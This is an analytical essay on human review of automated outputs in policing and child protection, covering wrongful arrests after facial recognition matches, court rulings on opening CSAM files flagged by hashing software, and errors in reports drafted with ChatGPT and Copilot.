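In November 2025, the Home Secretary commissioned HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to review facial recognition searches made after a crime. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, and HMICFRS published its findings in November 2026.

HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. According to passages quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, some did not know that a match is intelligence (a lead to follow up) rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers' heavy reliance on the technology "led to inappropriate investigative action". Experienced investigators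 generally understood the limits, but Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request a search.

The Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users at the same time. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

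Those 779 people were 13% of the users who could have answered, and they may not be typical. If officers interested in the subject were more likely to reply, the true level of misunderstanding is higher. The survey also covered people who use the database, but the person who decides on an arrest is often an investigator who gets the result from someone else. Existing guidance and training are mostly for operators, so investigators may know less. However, an officer who gets the legal question wrong may still check a suspect's alibi. The survey measured knowledge, and nobody has measured how often investigators corroborate matches.

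Forces have a way to find out, because they are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC gives the results from figures held by the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

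These figures add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales. Twelve forces demonstrably met or exceeded the requirement. Some of the 22 may have carried out audits without reporting them properly. Forces also often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to their investigations, and could not clearly show that their performance had improved. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether bias in the software had contributed to any wrongful arrests. It made 16 recommendations, including national standards and better training for investigators.

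The data-protection regulator, the ICO, reached similar conclusions in its audits. In South Wales and Gwent, it found a high level of assurance that the forces had suitable procedures (ICO, 2025). After the ICO audited Essex and Leicestershire, its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) urged every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist, and identified ways to strengthen training. By August 2026 the regulator had found mixed compliance, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that, across the five forces audited, compliance was better for live facial recognition than for searches of stored images.

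London's Metropolitan Police fitted this pattern in November 2026. Biometric Update reports that the ICO made 18 recommendations about the force's retrospective searches and 11 about its live cameras, and that all three it marked urgent concerned the searches. The force's data protection officer appeared "detached from the oversight and management" of the searches. The ICO still rated both uses of facial recognition as "reasonable" overall.

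Police forces have put more work into governing live facial recognition than searches after a crime, perhaps because live cameras have attracted far more public controversy. But a wrong match after a crime can lead directly to the wrong person being held in a police cell, while a wrong live alert usually leads to a stop that an identity check can end within minutes.

The ICO's audits examine governance and the handling of personal data. A force could satisfy every recommendation about retention and training records and still arrest people on uncorroborated matches.

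### An arrest in Southampton

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the Southampton home he shares with his parents. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he had never been. When he opened the door, he assumed the officers wanted footage from his video doorbell, according to Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. They handcuffed him, held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2 a.m. Wilding and Booth give enough detail to follow the case through each check.

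Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They took no further action but kept the picture. In December 2024 the UK's biometrics commissioner had voiced concern about police keeping images of people they never charge. The picture was about five years old. Choudhury thought the burglar in the footage looked about 18, so the old photograph may have resembled the burglar more than Choudhury did by then.

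The software matched the photograph with the burglary footage. Thames Valley Police later admitted to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

The force defends the arrest by saying it was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match. But the experiments give reason to distrust this kind of second look at the same faces. Choudhury says the burglar had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair, while he has a beard.

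The force's public explanation mentions no evidence other than the match and the visual assessment. Choudhury's home was 100 miles from the burglary, which should have prompted someone to ask why he would have been there.

Choudhury offered the officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they took him into custody anyway. Checking with his employer might have taken an hour, and the burglary was hardly too urgent for that.

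According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they had known he wasn't the suspect after looking at the footage and at his picture. A careful comparison of the faces was therefore enough to expose the mistake, but by the time someone made one, he was already in custody.

The force denies that the arrest was unlawful, and it may be right. English law lets police arrest a person on reasonable suspicion, which is far short of proof, so an arrest can be both lawful and mistaken. The response to Choudhury's complaint is more discouraging. An officer told him that, because facial recognition was already under strategic review, there was no need to raise his case "as part of wider organisational learning". The operator and the investigators can't learn from the mistake if nobody tells them they were wrong.

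Cases like this are also missing from national statistics. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to Liberty Investigates, and nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. Around the time of Choudhury's arrest, South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom it had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match and held for 13 hours.

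### Arrests in the United States

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the broadest review of what American police do with a match. It examined records from 23 police departments that kept detailed documents on their use of facial recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

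The 15 departments make up 65% of the 23, but one such arrest is enough to put a department among the 15, so this doesn't mean that 65% of arrests lacked corroboration. The 23 are also not a random sample, since most American departments keep few records of these searches, and those with poor records might well be worse. The review does show that the problem extends beyond one or two badly run departments.

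Two police departments in North Dakota responded differently to the same facial recognition match, although most of the details come from a lawsuit that no court has decided. In spring 2025 a woman used stolen identities to take money from banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo. Facial recognition software from Clearview AI matched a photograph from a fake identity card with Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo police looked at the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. A Fargo detective, however, obtained a warrant for Lipps's arrest.

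US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 December, and she says she lost her home and car during that time. Her complaint alleges that the detective never checked her financial records, which showed she was in Tennessee during the thefts, and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage did not have. City officials acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026. Both departments had the same match from the same software, but only one had her arrested, so the software was not the reason for the difference.

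The other American cases mostly follow the same pattern. The table gives the plaintiffs' accounts, with details from Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* and ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

| Person arrested | What the software suggested | Evidence against the match |
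|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger, Nevada, 2023 | A casino had banned him | He was carrying several identity documents in a different name |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | He was a possible match for a man who tried to lure a child at a restaurant | He lived more than 300 miles away, while the suspect was supposedly a regular customer |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | He had committed cheque fraud | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |

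The officer who arrested Killinger did consult somebody else. He phoned his sergeant about the conflict between the casino's match and the documents, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that they could confirm his identity from his fingerprints. The officer also suspected that Killinger had accomplices at the state's licensing agency, which would have explained the genuine-looking licence. This fits the definition of automation bias much better than most examples people give, because the officer had evidence against the match and looked for a way to explain it away. He has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

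Police needed a warrant to arrest Lipps and Dillon, which was a further safeguard. But whoever approves a warrant relies on what the officer writes. Lipps alleges that Fargo police presented the match as a positive identification, and Dillon alleges that the officer left out important evidence in his favour. A judge who reads only "identified by facial recognition" has little to review, like the Basque judges who see a risk level without the answers it is based on.

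Nobody knows how common wrongful arrests are, partly because there is no reliable total of searches or arrests to compare them with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026, including Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. Common Dreams put the number at 15 in June, and Clare Garvie, a lawyer at the Policing Project, put it at 16 in September. New cases alone can't explain the differences between these counts, all of which depend on people finding out that facial recognition was involved. According to an ACLU lawyer, some police deliberately avoid recording its use.

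In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who had him arrested, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued unless they violate clearly established rights. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Osorio still has to prove that the detective had no other evidence. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts. Still, the prospect of being sued personally might influence a detective more than the police department's policy did. Under that policy a match was already only a lead, but Osorio was jailed anyway.

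### Detroit's rules

Robert Williams sued Detroit over his arrest, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures. Under the settlement, as the ACLU, which represented him, describes it:

- Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not put someone in a line-up on the strength of a facial recognition lead unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
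- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The second rule is the most useful. Detroit requires independent evidence before police show the matched picture to a witness, an obvious next step that a policy calling a match "only a lead" doesn't address. Without this requirement, one resemblance could produce both the match and the witness's identification, which would look like two pieces of evidence. Officers can also tell more easily whether they have followed this rule than whether they have treated a match cautiously.

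Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023 and nine in 2025. This 91% drop probably means that fewer innocent people came up as candidates, which is a benefit. It does not show that officers became better at reviewing matches, because the number of searches does not measure how often they catch errors.

Nine searches without a wrongful arrest in 2025 would be weak evidence that the rules work. Even if review were so poor that one search in ten ended in a wrongful arrest, there would be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of nine searches producing none.

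The fall may have happened because officers stopped running searches that were unlikely to help, or decided that a search wasn't worth the extra work of finding independent evidence first. Some may have feared another lawsuit. If so, some crimes that a careful search could have solved may have gone unsolved.

Police can also ask another agency to run a search. Fargo police got their match from neighbouring West Fargo, which held the Clearview licence and says it received "numerous requests" from Fargo officers, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. A count of searches on Fargo's own systems would have missed the search that led to Lipps being jailed. I know of no evidence that Detroit officers have done the same, but the city's total could not rule this out unless it included searches other agencies ran for them.

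The audit of old warrants would test review better than the number of searches does. For each case, auditors could record what evidence police had besides the match, whether it came from an independent source, and whether the charges held up. Repeating the audit for warrants issued since the settlement would show whether officers now corroborate their matches, but there are so few searches a year that collecting enough cases would take a long time.

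## Platform reports of child sexual abuse to police

Police often learn of suspected sharing of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only when a company such as Snapchat or Google reports one of its users, whereas they already have a crime to investigate when they search a database for a face. Software finds the file, and a person may look at it at the company, at a national clearing house or only once it reaches the police.

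In American law, it matters who views a reported file first. An officer who opens a user's video to check whether the software was right may be carrying out a search, and so may need a warrant, whereas comparing two photographs from police files doesn't open anything private. If the software was wrong, viewing the video clears the user but also exposes material that police had no good reason to see.

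### From the scan to the search warrant

Federal law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM that they know about, but it doesn't require them to look for it. Many scan voluntarily. Their reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. A report usually takes this route:

1. The platform's software flags a file.
2. An employee opens the file to check it, or the company skips this step.
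3. The company sends NCMEC a form with the file and details of the account. One field asks whether the company viewed the entire file.
4. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and forwards the report to police there.
5. Police examine the report, find out who holds the internet account and decide whether to apply for a warrant to search the person's home and devices.

Software can flag a file in two ways. One is to look for copies of known material. The program calculates a *hash value*, a string of characters derived from the file's contents, and compares it with the values of files that somebody has already identified as CSAM. Changing a single pixel changes the value, so a user could avoid an exact match by altering a picture slightly. Microsoft's PhotoDNA counters this by comparing pieces of the file, as Wisconsin's lawyers Kaul, Conway and Blimling explain in their *Brief in Opposition*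 to a petition discussed below. The other way is to use a *classifier*, a program trained on examples to estimate whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse.

A match relies on an earlier human decision, because somebody viewed the original file and put it on the list. If that person listed an innocent photograph by mistake, every later match to it repeats the mistake, even if the comparison is accurate. When a classifier flags a new image, nobody has made that earlier decision, so if no employee opens the file, the first person to judge it may be a police officer.

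The case of Michael Gasper shows how far a report can travel before anyone looks. In January 2023 Snapchat's software flagged a 16-second video in his account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Michael Joseph Gasper*, decided in January 2026, describes what followed:

| Organisation | What it did with the video | Did a person view it? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | Matched it to known CSAM with PhotoDNA and reported it | No |
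| NCMEC | Matched it to visually similar files that its staff had viewed and categorised | No |
| Wisconsin Department of Justice | Confirmed that it was CSAM, then obtained the internet account holder's name and address | Yes, an analyst |
| Waukesha County Sheriff's Office | Confirmed it again, then obtained a warrant for Gasper's home and devices | Yes, a detective |

Snapchat and NCMEC both passed the video on by default, without anyone there checking it first. Two government employees had seen it before the detective applied for the search warrant.

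Viewing the video could establish what it showed, but not who had uploaded it. An internet provider's records identify an account holder, and several people in a household may share the connection. Police found better evidence when they searched Gasper's home. His phone contained ten CSAM files, and he admitted that he had accessed and stored such material on it. Many of the facial recognition arrests lacked such independent evidence, although police obtained it in Gasper's case only by searching his home and devices.

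### Repeating a private search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. Police usually need a warrant to search something private. Under the *private-search doctrine*, they may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, because that search has already ended the owner's expectation of privacy. They need a warrant to go significantly further.

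Two older Supreme Court cases define the doctrine. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a package that a forklift had damaged and found bags of white powder. They called federal drug agents, one of whom reopened the box and tested the powder. The Court held that he had not needed a warrant to look inside, because it was a "virtual certainty" that the box held nothing else of significance, so he would learn nothing by looking that the employees had not already told him.

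The Court reached the opposite result in *Walter v. United States* (1980). A company had received packages of film by mistake. Its employees saw suggestive drawings and explicit descriptions on the boxes, and one held a film up to the light but could not make out the pictures. The FBI then watched the films with a projector. The Court treated the screening as a separate search because, until then, one could only infer what was on the films.

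When a platform employee has opened the flagged file, the case resembles *Jacobsen*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard one such case, *State v. Rauch Sharak*, alongside Gasper's. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026), Google's software flagged images and an employee viewed them before Google reported them. An officer later viewed the same files without a warrant. The court unanimously upheld the conviction, Courthouse News reported.

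Rauch Sharak's case also raised the question of whether Google was acting privately. The Fourth Amendment applies to a company's search if the company acts as an instrument of the government, which depends on how far the government took part. The court held that Google was a private actor because the government had no part in its general scan of users' photographs. Lawmakers could require an employee to look at every file before reporting it, but the more closely the government prescribes the search, the harder it becomes to call it private.

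If nobody at the platform has viewed a file, NCMEC's staff can't readily view it on the company's behalf. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government for Fourth Amendment purposes, so NCMEC faces the same question as the police about whether it may open the file. The "viewed" field on the form can therefore determine what everyone who later handles the report may do.

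### *Wilson* and *Gasper*

American courts disagree about what happens when software has matched a file but nobody at the company has opened it.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to images that its employees had previously classified as CSAM. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's own files. A police agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described them in an application for one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had gone beyond Google's search. Google's report had given the police only a category for the images, and opening them showed the agent what they depicted, which helped him obtain the warrant. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached a similar conclusion in *United States v. Maher* (2024).

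Five of Wisconsin's seven justices rejected this reasoning in *Gasper*. Writing for them, Justice Annette Ziegler held that a private search does not require a person to view the file. PhotoDNA had already inspected the video to flag it, and an officer who watched it was virtually certain to find nothing else significant. An officer may notice more than the company did, just as the agent in *Jacobsen* learned what the powder was. The majority also thought it incoherent to say that a user has no privacy interest in a flagged video but keeps one in its details.

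The majority followed the Fifth and Sixth Circuits. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit had asked why police should be free to re-examine a file after an employee had viewed it quickly and possibly misjudged it, but not after software had compared it more accurately.

Justice Susan Crawford disagreed, and Justice Rebecca Dallet joined her on this point. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope*, Crawford described the scan as a tentative yes-or-no answer about whether a file belonged to a category of contraband. Police opened the video and watched it instead of repeating the scan. She compared the report to a tip about a drug house, which police need a warrant to enter and check however reliable the informant is.

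The dispute is about whether a match is more like the opened box in *Jacobsen* or the labelled films in *Walter*. If the match is correct, the majority has the stronger practical argument, since the officer sees a copy of something that other people have already identified as abuse. But an officer opens the file partly to find out whether the match is correct. The majority says that viewing a video lets police decide whether it warrants a fuller investigation, which would make little sense if they could learn nothing new from it. If the software has matched a person's file wrongly, the officer's viewing exposes its contents for the first time.

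| What happened at the company | *Gasper* | *Wilson* |
|---|---|---|
| An employee opened the file | Police may open it without a warrant | Police may open it without a warrant |
| Software matched a known file, and nobody opened it | Police may open it without a warrant | Police need a warrant |
| A classifier flagged a new file, and nobody opened it | Not decided | Police need a warrant, on the same reasoning |

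*Gasper* should not easily extend to the last row, because the majority relied on a comparison with known CSAM and a classifier makes no such comparison. A classifier might estimate a 90% chance that a new image is CSAM, which could justify further investigation but falls short of virtual certainty.

### How certain is a match?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court does not specify an error rate at which certainty is no longer "virtual". It borrows another court's test, which is whether there is more than a "remote or highly unlikely possibility" of finding something significant that the private party had not reported.

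Its evidence about PhotoDNA came from one witness, the detective, who testified that he had never received a PhotoDNA or other hash match that turned out not to be pornographic. This suggests that errors are uncommon but doesn't show how uncommon. If 3% of all matches were wrong and he had opened 100 of them, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) that he would have seen no mistakes. A published test on many files would be better evidence than one officer's memory of his caseload.

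The trial court had excluded the evidence partly because it thought the match depended on MD5, an older method of calculating hash values. It considered MD5 insecure because two different files can share a value. The detective had testified that PhotoDNA did not use an MD5 value for the whole file. But NCMEC includes one on its reports to help investigators, and the detective had cited it in his search warrant application, so a judge might easily have taken it for the basis of the match.

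The majority made the opposite simplification when it adopted *Miller*'s point that common hash algorithms catalogue every pixel and said that PhotoDNA performs a "pixel-by-pixel analysis". Exact hashing is sensitive to every pixel, but PhotoDNA has to tolerate small changes to catch altered copies. A PhotoDNA match therefore shows that two files are very similar, but it is much weaker evidence than an exact match that they are identical. PhotoDNA may still be extremely reliable, but evidence about one method cannot establish the accuracy of the other.

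The ruling is unclear about whether the software's accuracy matters. In one passage, the majority doubts that unreliable software would change the analysis, because the question is what the company searched. The Wisconsin State Public Defender points out that a footnote suggests otherwise. If a match has to create virtual certainty, the software's error rate ought to matter a great deal.

The burden of proof makes this more important. In Wisconsin, once the state says that a search was private, the defendant must show that the police went beyond it. In *Wilson*, by contrast, the government had to justify the agent's warrantless look. A company holds most of the information about how well its scanning works, and a defendant may have no way of getting it.

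### A warrant does not guarantee that anyone looks

Requiring a warrant adds review by a judge before police open the file. Whether *Wilson* therefore provides more human review than *Gasper* depends on what police do with the match.

Crawford thought that police should have obtained a warrant before opening Gasper's video, but that the match and the internet account details were enough to justify searching his home even if nobody had watched the video. Ziegler thought that the report alone was probably sufficient, and argued that viewing the file first was a less intrusive step. On either justice's view, a judge could authorise a home search based on a match that no person had checked.

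For a user whom the software has wrongly matched, a home search could be much worse than an officer opening one file. Police might seize every phone and computer in the house before anyone noticed the error. The safest approach is probably for police to ask a judge for permission to open the file, look at it, and ask again before searching the home. This takes two applications, and neither ruling requires police to do it in every case.

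Breaking the rule may also have little effect on a prosecution. None of the seven Wisconsin justices would have excluded the files on Gasper's phone. Justice Dallet thought that police had gone too far but had acted in good faith, given how unsettled the law was. Justice Crawford would have excluded the reported video, but not what police found on the phone.

Lexipol, an American police-training company, still advises officers to obtain a warrant before they view a file that only a computer program has identified, because many courts disagree with *Gasper*. The advice is sensible for officers whose cases might reach federal court, but it adds work to every report that no platform employee has viewed.

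### The petitions to the US Supreme Court

In April 2026, Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. Wisconsin waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response. By early September the Court had not ruled on the petition and had listed it for the justices' private conference on 28 September, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

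In their response, Kaul and colleagues accept that courts are divided over the private-search question but argue that this is the wrong case to settle it. The trial court has not convicted Gasper and still has to consider his other objections to the evidence, so they say there is no final judgment for the Supreme Court to review. They add that winning would not help him, because the files from his phone would remain in evidence. Because these arguments are procedural, a refusal to hear the case would not mean that the Court agreed with Wisconsin about human viewing and software.

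Another argument is that users give up Fourth Amendment protection by accepting a company's terms, so police need no warrant whether or not anyone at the company has opened the file. Wisconsin's court of appeals ruled against Gasper on the ground that Snapchat's terms of service left him no reasonable expectation of privacy in the video, but the state's supreme court vacated that decision and did not decide the point. In May 2026, the federal Seventh Circuit accepted a similar argument against Adam Blocker, according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by his lawyers, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026).

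Blocker's lawyers argue that this conflicts with *Chatrie v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year. The Court held that people do not, just by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do", share private information with third parties in a way that leaves the government free to use it. *Chatrie* makes the argument from terms of service harder to defend, but it would not decide Gasper's case, because a user who has a right to privacy in a file can still lose that right under the private-search doctrine once the company has searched the file.

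### Too many reports to look at

The CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports from around the world in 2023. For Stanford's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at platforms, at NCMEC and in law enforcement about how well the system was working. They found that officers were overwhelmed and struggled above all to tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports that each describe one uploaded image might look much the same, even though investigating one would uncover a child whom the user was abusing and investigating the other would turn up nothing.

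Platforms made reports harder to sort by leaving out useful information about the user or the file. Some also failed to record whether an employee had viewed the file. If the box for this was unticked, either nobody had viewed the file or somebody had and the company's system had not reported it. Where police need a warrant to open an unviewed file, a missing tick can lead them to apply to a judge unnecessarily.

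A warrant requirement also affects which cases police choose, because officers have to decide which applications are worth making before they see any of the files. They may have only the company's description to guide them, whereas officers who can open every file can start with the ones that show the most serious abuse.

An employee's review can therefore save police a good deal of time, but the company has to pay people to view material that can traumatise them. In her separate opinion in *Gasper*, Ziegler warned that making platforms view suspected CSAM before reporting it could cause needless secondary trauma and conflict with victims' rights and privacy laws. A company that reports everything its software matches avoids the expense and the trauma to staff, but leaves the police to sort the reports.

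The case for reporting a file without employee review is fairly strong when the file matches known abuse material, since a reviewer would usually confirm the match. It is much weaker when a classifier has only flagged the file as likely abuse. Such a file may be innocent, and reporting it unchecked adds to the reports police must sort through. Where police need a warrant to open the file, they cannot quickly find out whether it is innocent.

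### A photograph for the doctor

An employee who opens a file can still misjudge it. In 2022 The New York Times reported the case of a father in San Francisco, whom it called Mark. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video consultation. Mark took them on his phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. Google's software flagged them, a person reviewed them, and Google disabled his account and reported him to NCMEC.

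The photographs were new, so no list of known files could have contained them. The reviewer had to judge them from what was visible, and they showed a naked child's genitals. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness that would have suggested a medical purpose. The pictures were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, but the reviewer could not have learned that from the pictures themselves.

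Under De-Arteaga and colleagues' distinction between diagnostic and prognostic tasks, this looks diagnostic, and therefore easier, because somebody could have found out the answer at the time. But as well as seeing the image, the reviewer needed to know why Mark had taken the photographs and whom he had sent them to. Google could have asked him before reporting him, although this would also warn a real abuser to destroy evidence. It could have searched his messages for an explanation, but that would have meant reading more of his private correspondence because of an uncertain flag.

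The police did get the context by obtaining warrants for the contents of Mark's Google account, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The police caught Google's error, but only after going through his private data. The investigator had trouble telling Mark he had been cleared, because Google had cut off his email and phone service along with the rest of his account. Google still refused to restore the account after the police closed the case.

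Nobody can tell from one such case how often reviewers make this mistake, but the case shows why the "viewed" field is a poor measure of review quality. A tick means that an employee saw the whole file, which makes it easier for police to open the file. It does not show whether the employee had the information needed to judge it, so Mark's report would have warranted the same tick as a report of serious abuse.

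### When EU law requires a person to confirm

American law lets platforms decide whether to have an employee review material before reporting it. The EU's interim rules on scanning private messages appear to require this review for some reports.

European privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, which would ordinarily prevent a provider from scanning them for abuse. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 created a temporary exemption for messaging and webmail services that choose to scan. Article 3 attaches conditions, including human oversight of the processing and human intervention where necessary. It also sets a specific rule about reports to police or to organisations such as NCMEC:

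| What the software detects | Must a person confirm it before the provider reports it? |
|---|---|
| Material previously identified as child sexual abuse | Not under this specific rule |
| Suspected abuse material that nobody has previously identified | Yes |
| Suspected solicitation of a child, often called grooming | Yes |

Under the rule, platforms can报告 matches to known files automatically, but a person must approve any report based on a classifier's prediction about a picture or conversation, where software is most likely to need human review. This is human authorisation in the strict sense, because the report should not be sent if the reviewer does nothing.

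The rule still covers only whether somebody confirms the material, not what they must consider. In Mark's case, a reviewer at Google approved the report. A provider in Europe could follow the same steps and make the same mistake, unless its reviewers could find out why a parent had taken a photograph. The exception for known material also depends on the list being correct.

The 2021 Regulation requires more evidence of errors than most of the laws discussed so far. Providers that use the exemption must publish annual reports with the number and proportion of false positives for each technology. But a provider can count only the false positives that someone discovers, and an automatic report about a wrongly matched file may never be counted if the police take no action and tell nobody why. The figures also exclude errors by the people who confirm the technology's results.

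The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. Providers then could not rely on it to scan private messages, even if a person would have confirmed every report. The EU reinstated a version of the exemption in July, which runs until April 2028.

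## Police and social-work documents drafted by generative AI

A platform's report to police identifies the file that software flagged. But when a language model drafts a court report or case note, the finished document need not show which sentences the model wrote, and the officer or social worker who signs it becomes the author of all of them.

### How signing a draft differs from approving a score

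| | Score or match | Drafted document |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One output | Every statement in the text, with one signature |
| Sign of uncertainty | Often a number, such as a similarity score | Usually none, since a guess can read as smoothly as a fact |
| Typical mistake | A wrong risk level or the wrong face | A false statement, a misleading description or a missing fact |
| What a later reviewer can check | Usually the records or photographs behind it | Often only the document itself |

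Missing facts are the hardest errors to catch. A social worker can check whether each sentence in a draft is true, but to find what was left out she would have to compare the draft with a recording, her own notes or her memory of the visit. A manager who wasn't there may have none of these.

The last row matters most in the long run. When Allegheny County's software displayed wrong scores, screeners could work around them because the family's history in the database was still correct. A drafted case note goes into that database, so the next social worker will read any mistake in it as part of the family's history, and any software that later scores the family from the database will use the mistake too.

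### A court report in Victoria

In 2023 a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders, and the report was meant to help it decide what longer-term protection the child needed.

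According to the state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024), the court report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later presented the same doll as evidence of good parenting, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". Other passages described violent and deviant behaviour as "alleged misconduct" and praised the parents' care.

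The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's text. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

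The manager gave the kind of human authorisation that rules require, but missed an error that was unusually easy to find. Both descriptions of the doll were in the same document, so the error could be found without a recording or a second source. If the draft had omitted the doll, the lawyer might have had no reason to look further.

The department's senior staff then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year to find out how far the problem had spread. They found signs of ChatGPT in documents from 100 of the cases, including American spelling, nonsensical references and overly positive descriptions of families. They judged that none of these documents could distort a risk assessment as badly as the court report could.

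The 100 cases are a rough guess at how often staff used the tool. Reviewers often couldn't tell generated text from the unit's generally poor work, and sometimes disagreed with each other. They could have flagged clumsy documents written by people, and would have missed generated text that read like an ordinary case note. The department had no drafts to compare with the final versions, because staff used their own ChatGPT accounts. Its logs showed only that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Ten of them replied when the chief information officer emailed to ask what they used it for.

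Drafting with an outside service can also send information out of the agency before anyone has approved the document, and a manager who later rejects the draft cannot undo the disclosure. The worker denied entering personal details, but OVIC concluded that the worker had probably typed in names, which disclosed the family's information to OpenAI.

The department had relied mainly on general technology and privacy policies. OVIC considered even the department's newer guidance on generative AI insufficient for child protection, because the department couldn't tell whether staff followed it. OVIC ordered the department to forbid child-protection staff to use such tools and to block a list of them until November 2026. Blocking the tools on work devices can't stop staff from using personal phones, but it doesn't rely on managers to notice flawed text.

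### A football match that never took place

The Victorian draft misdescribed facts in the case, but in Birmingham, software gave police an account of an event that had not happened. West Midlands Police were advising the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and emergency services, on Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The group advised giving the visiting club no tickets for its supporters.

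*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the then chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, lists eight inaccuracies in a written report that a police force gave to a safety advisory group. One was a reference to a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Someone at the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination, meaning false information that a model presents as fact.

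Whether AI contributed to the ban depends on the false statement in question. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, says that some of the questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from an AI search.

| Date in 2025 | What police gave the group | Known problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A spoken briefing | One discrepancy about the burning of flags, but no other material inaccuracy |
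| 10 October | A letter | Inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | Another spoken briefing, after which the group decided on no away tickets | It did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 October | A written report for a fresh look at the decision | The invented West Ham match, the letter's inaccuracies and some new ones |

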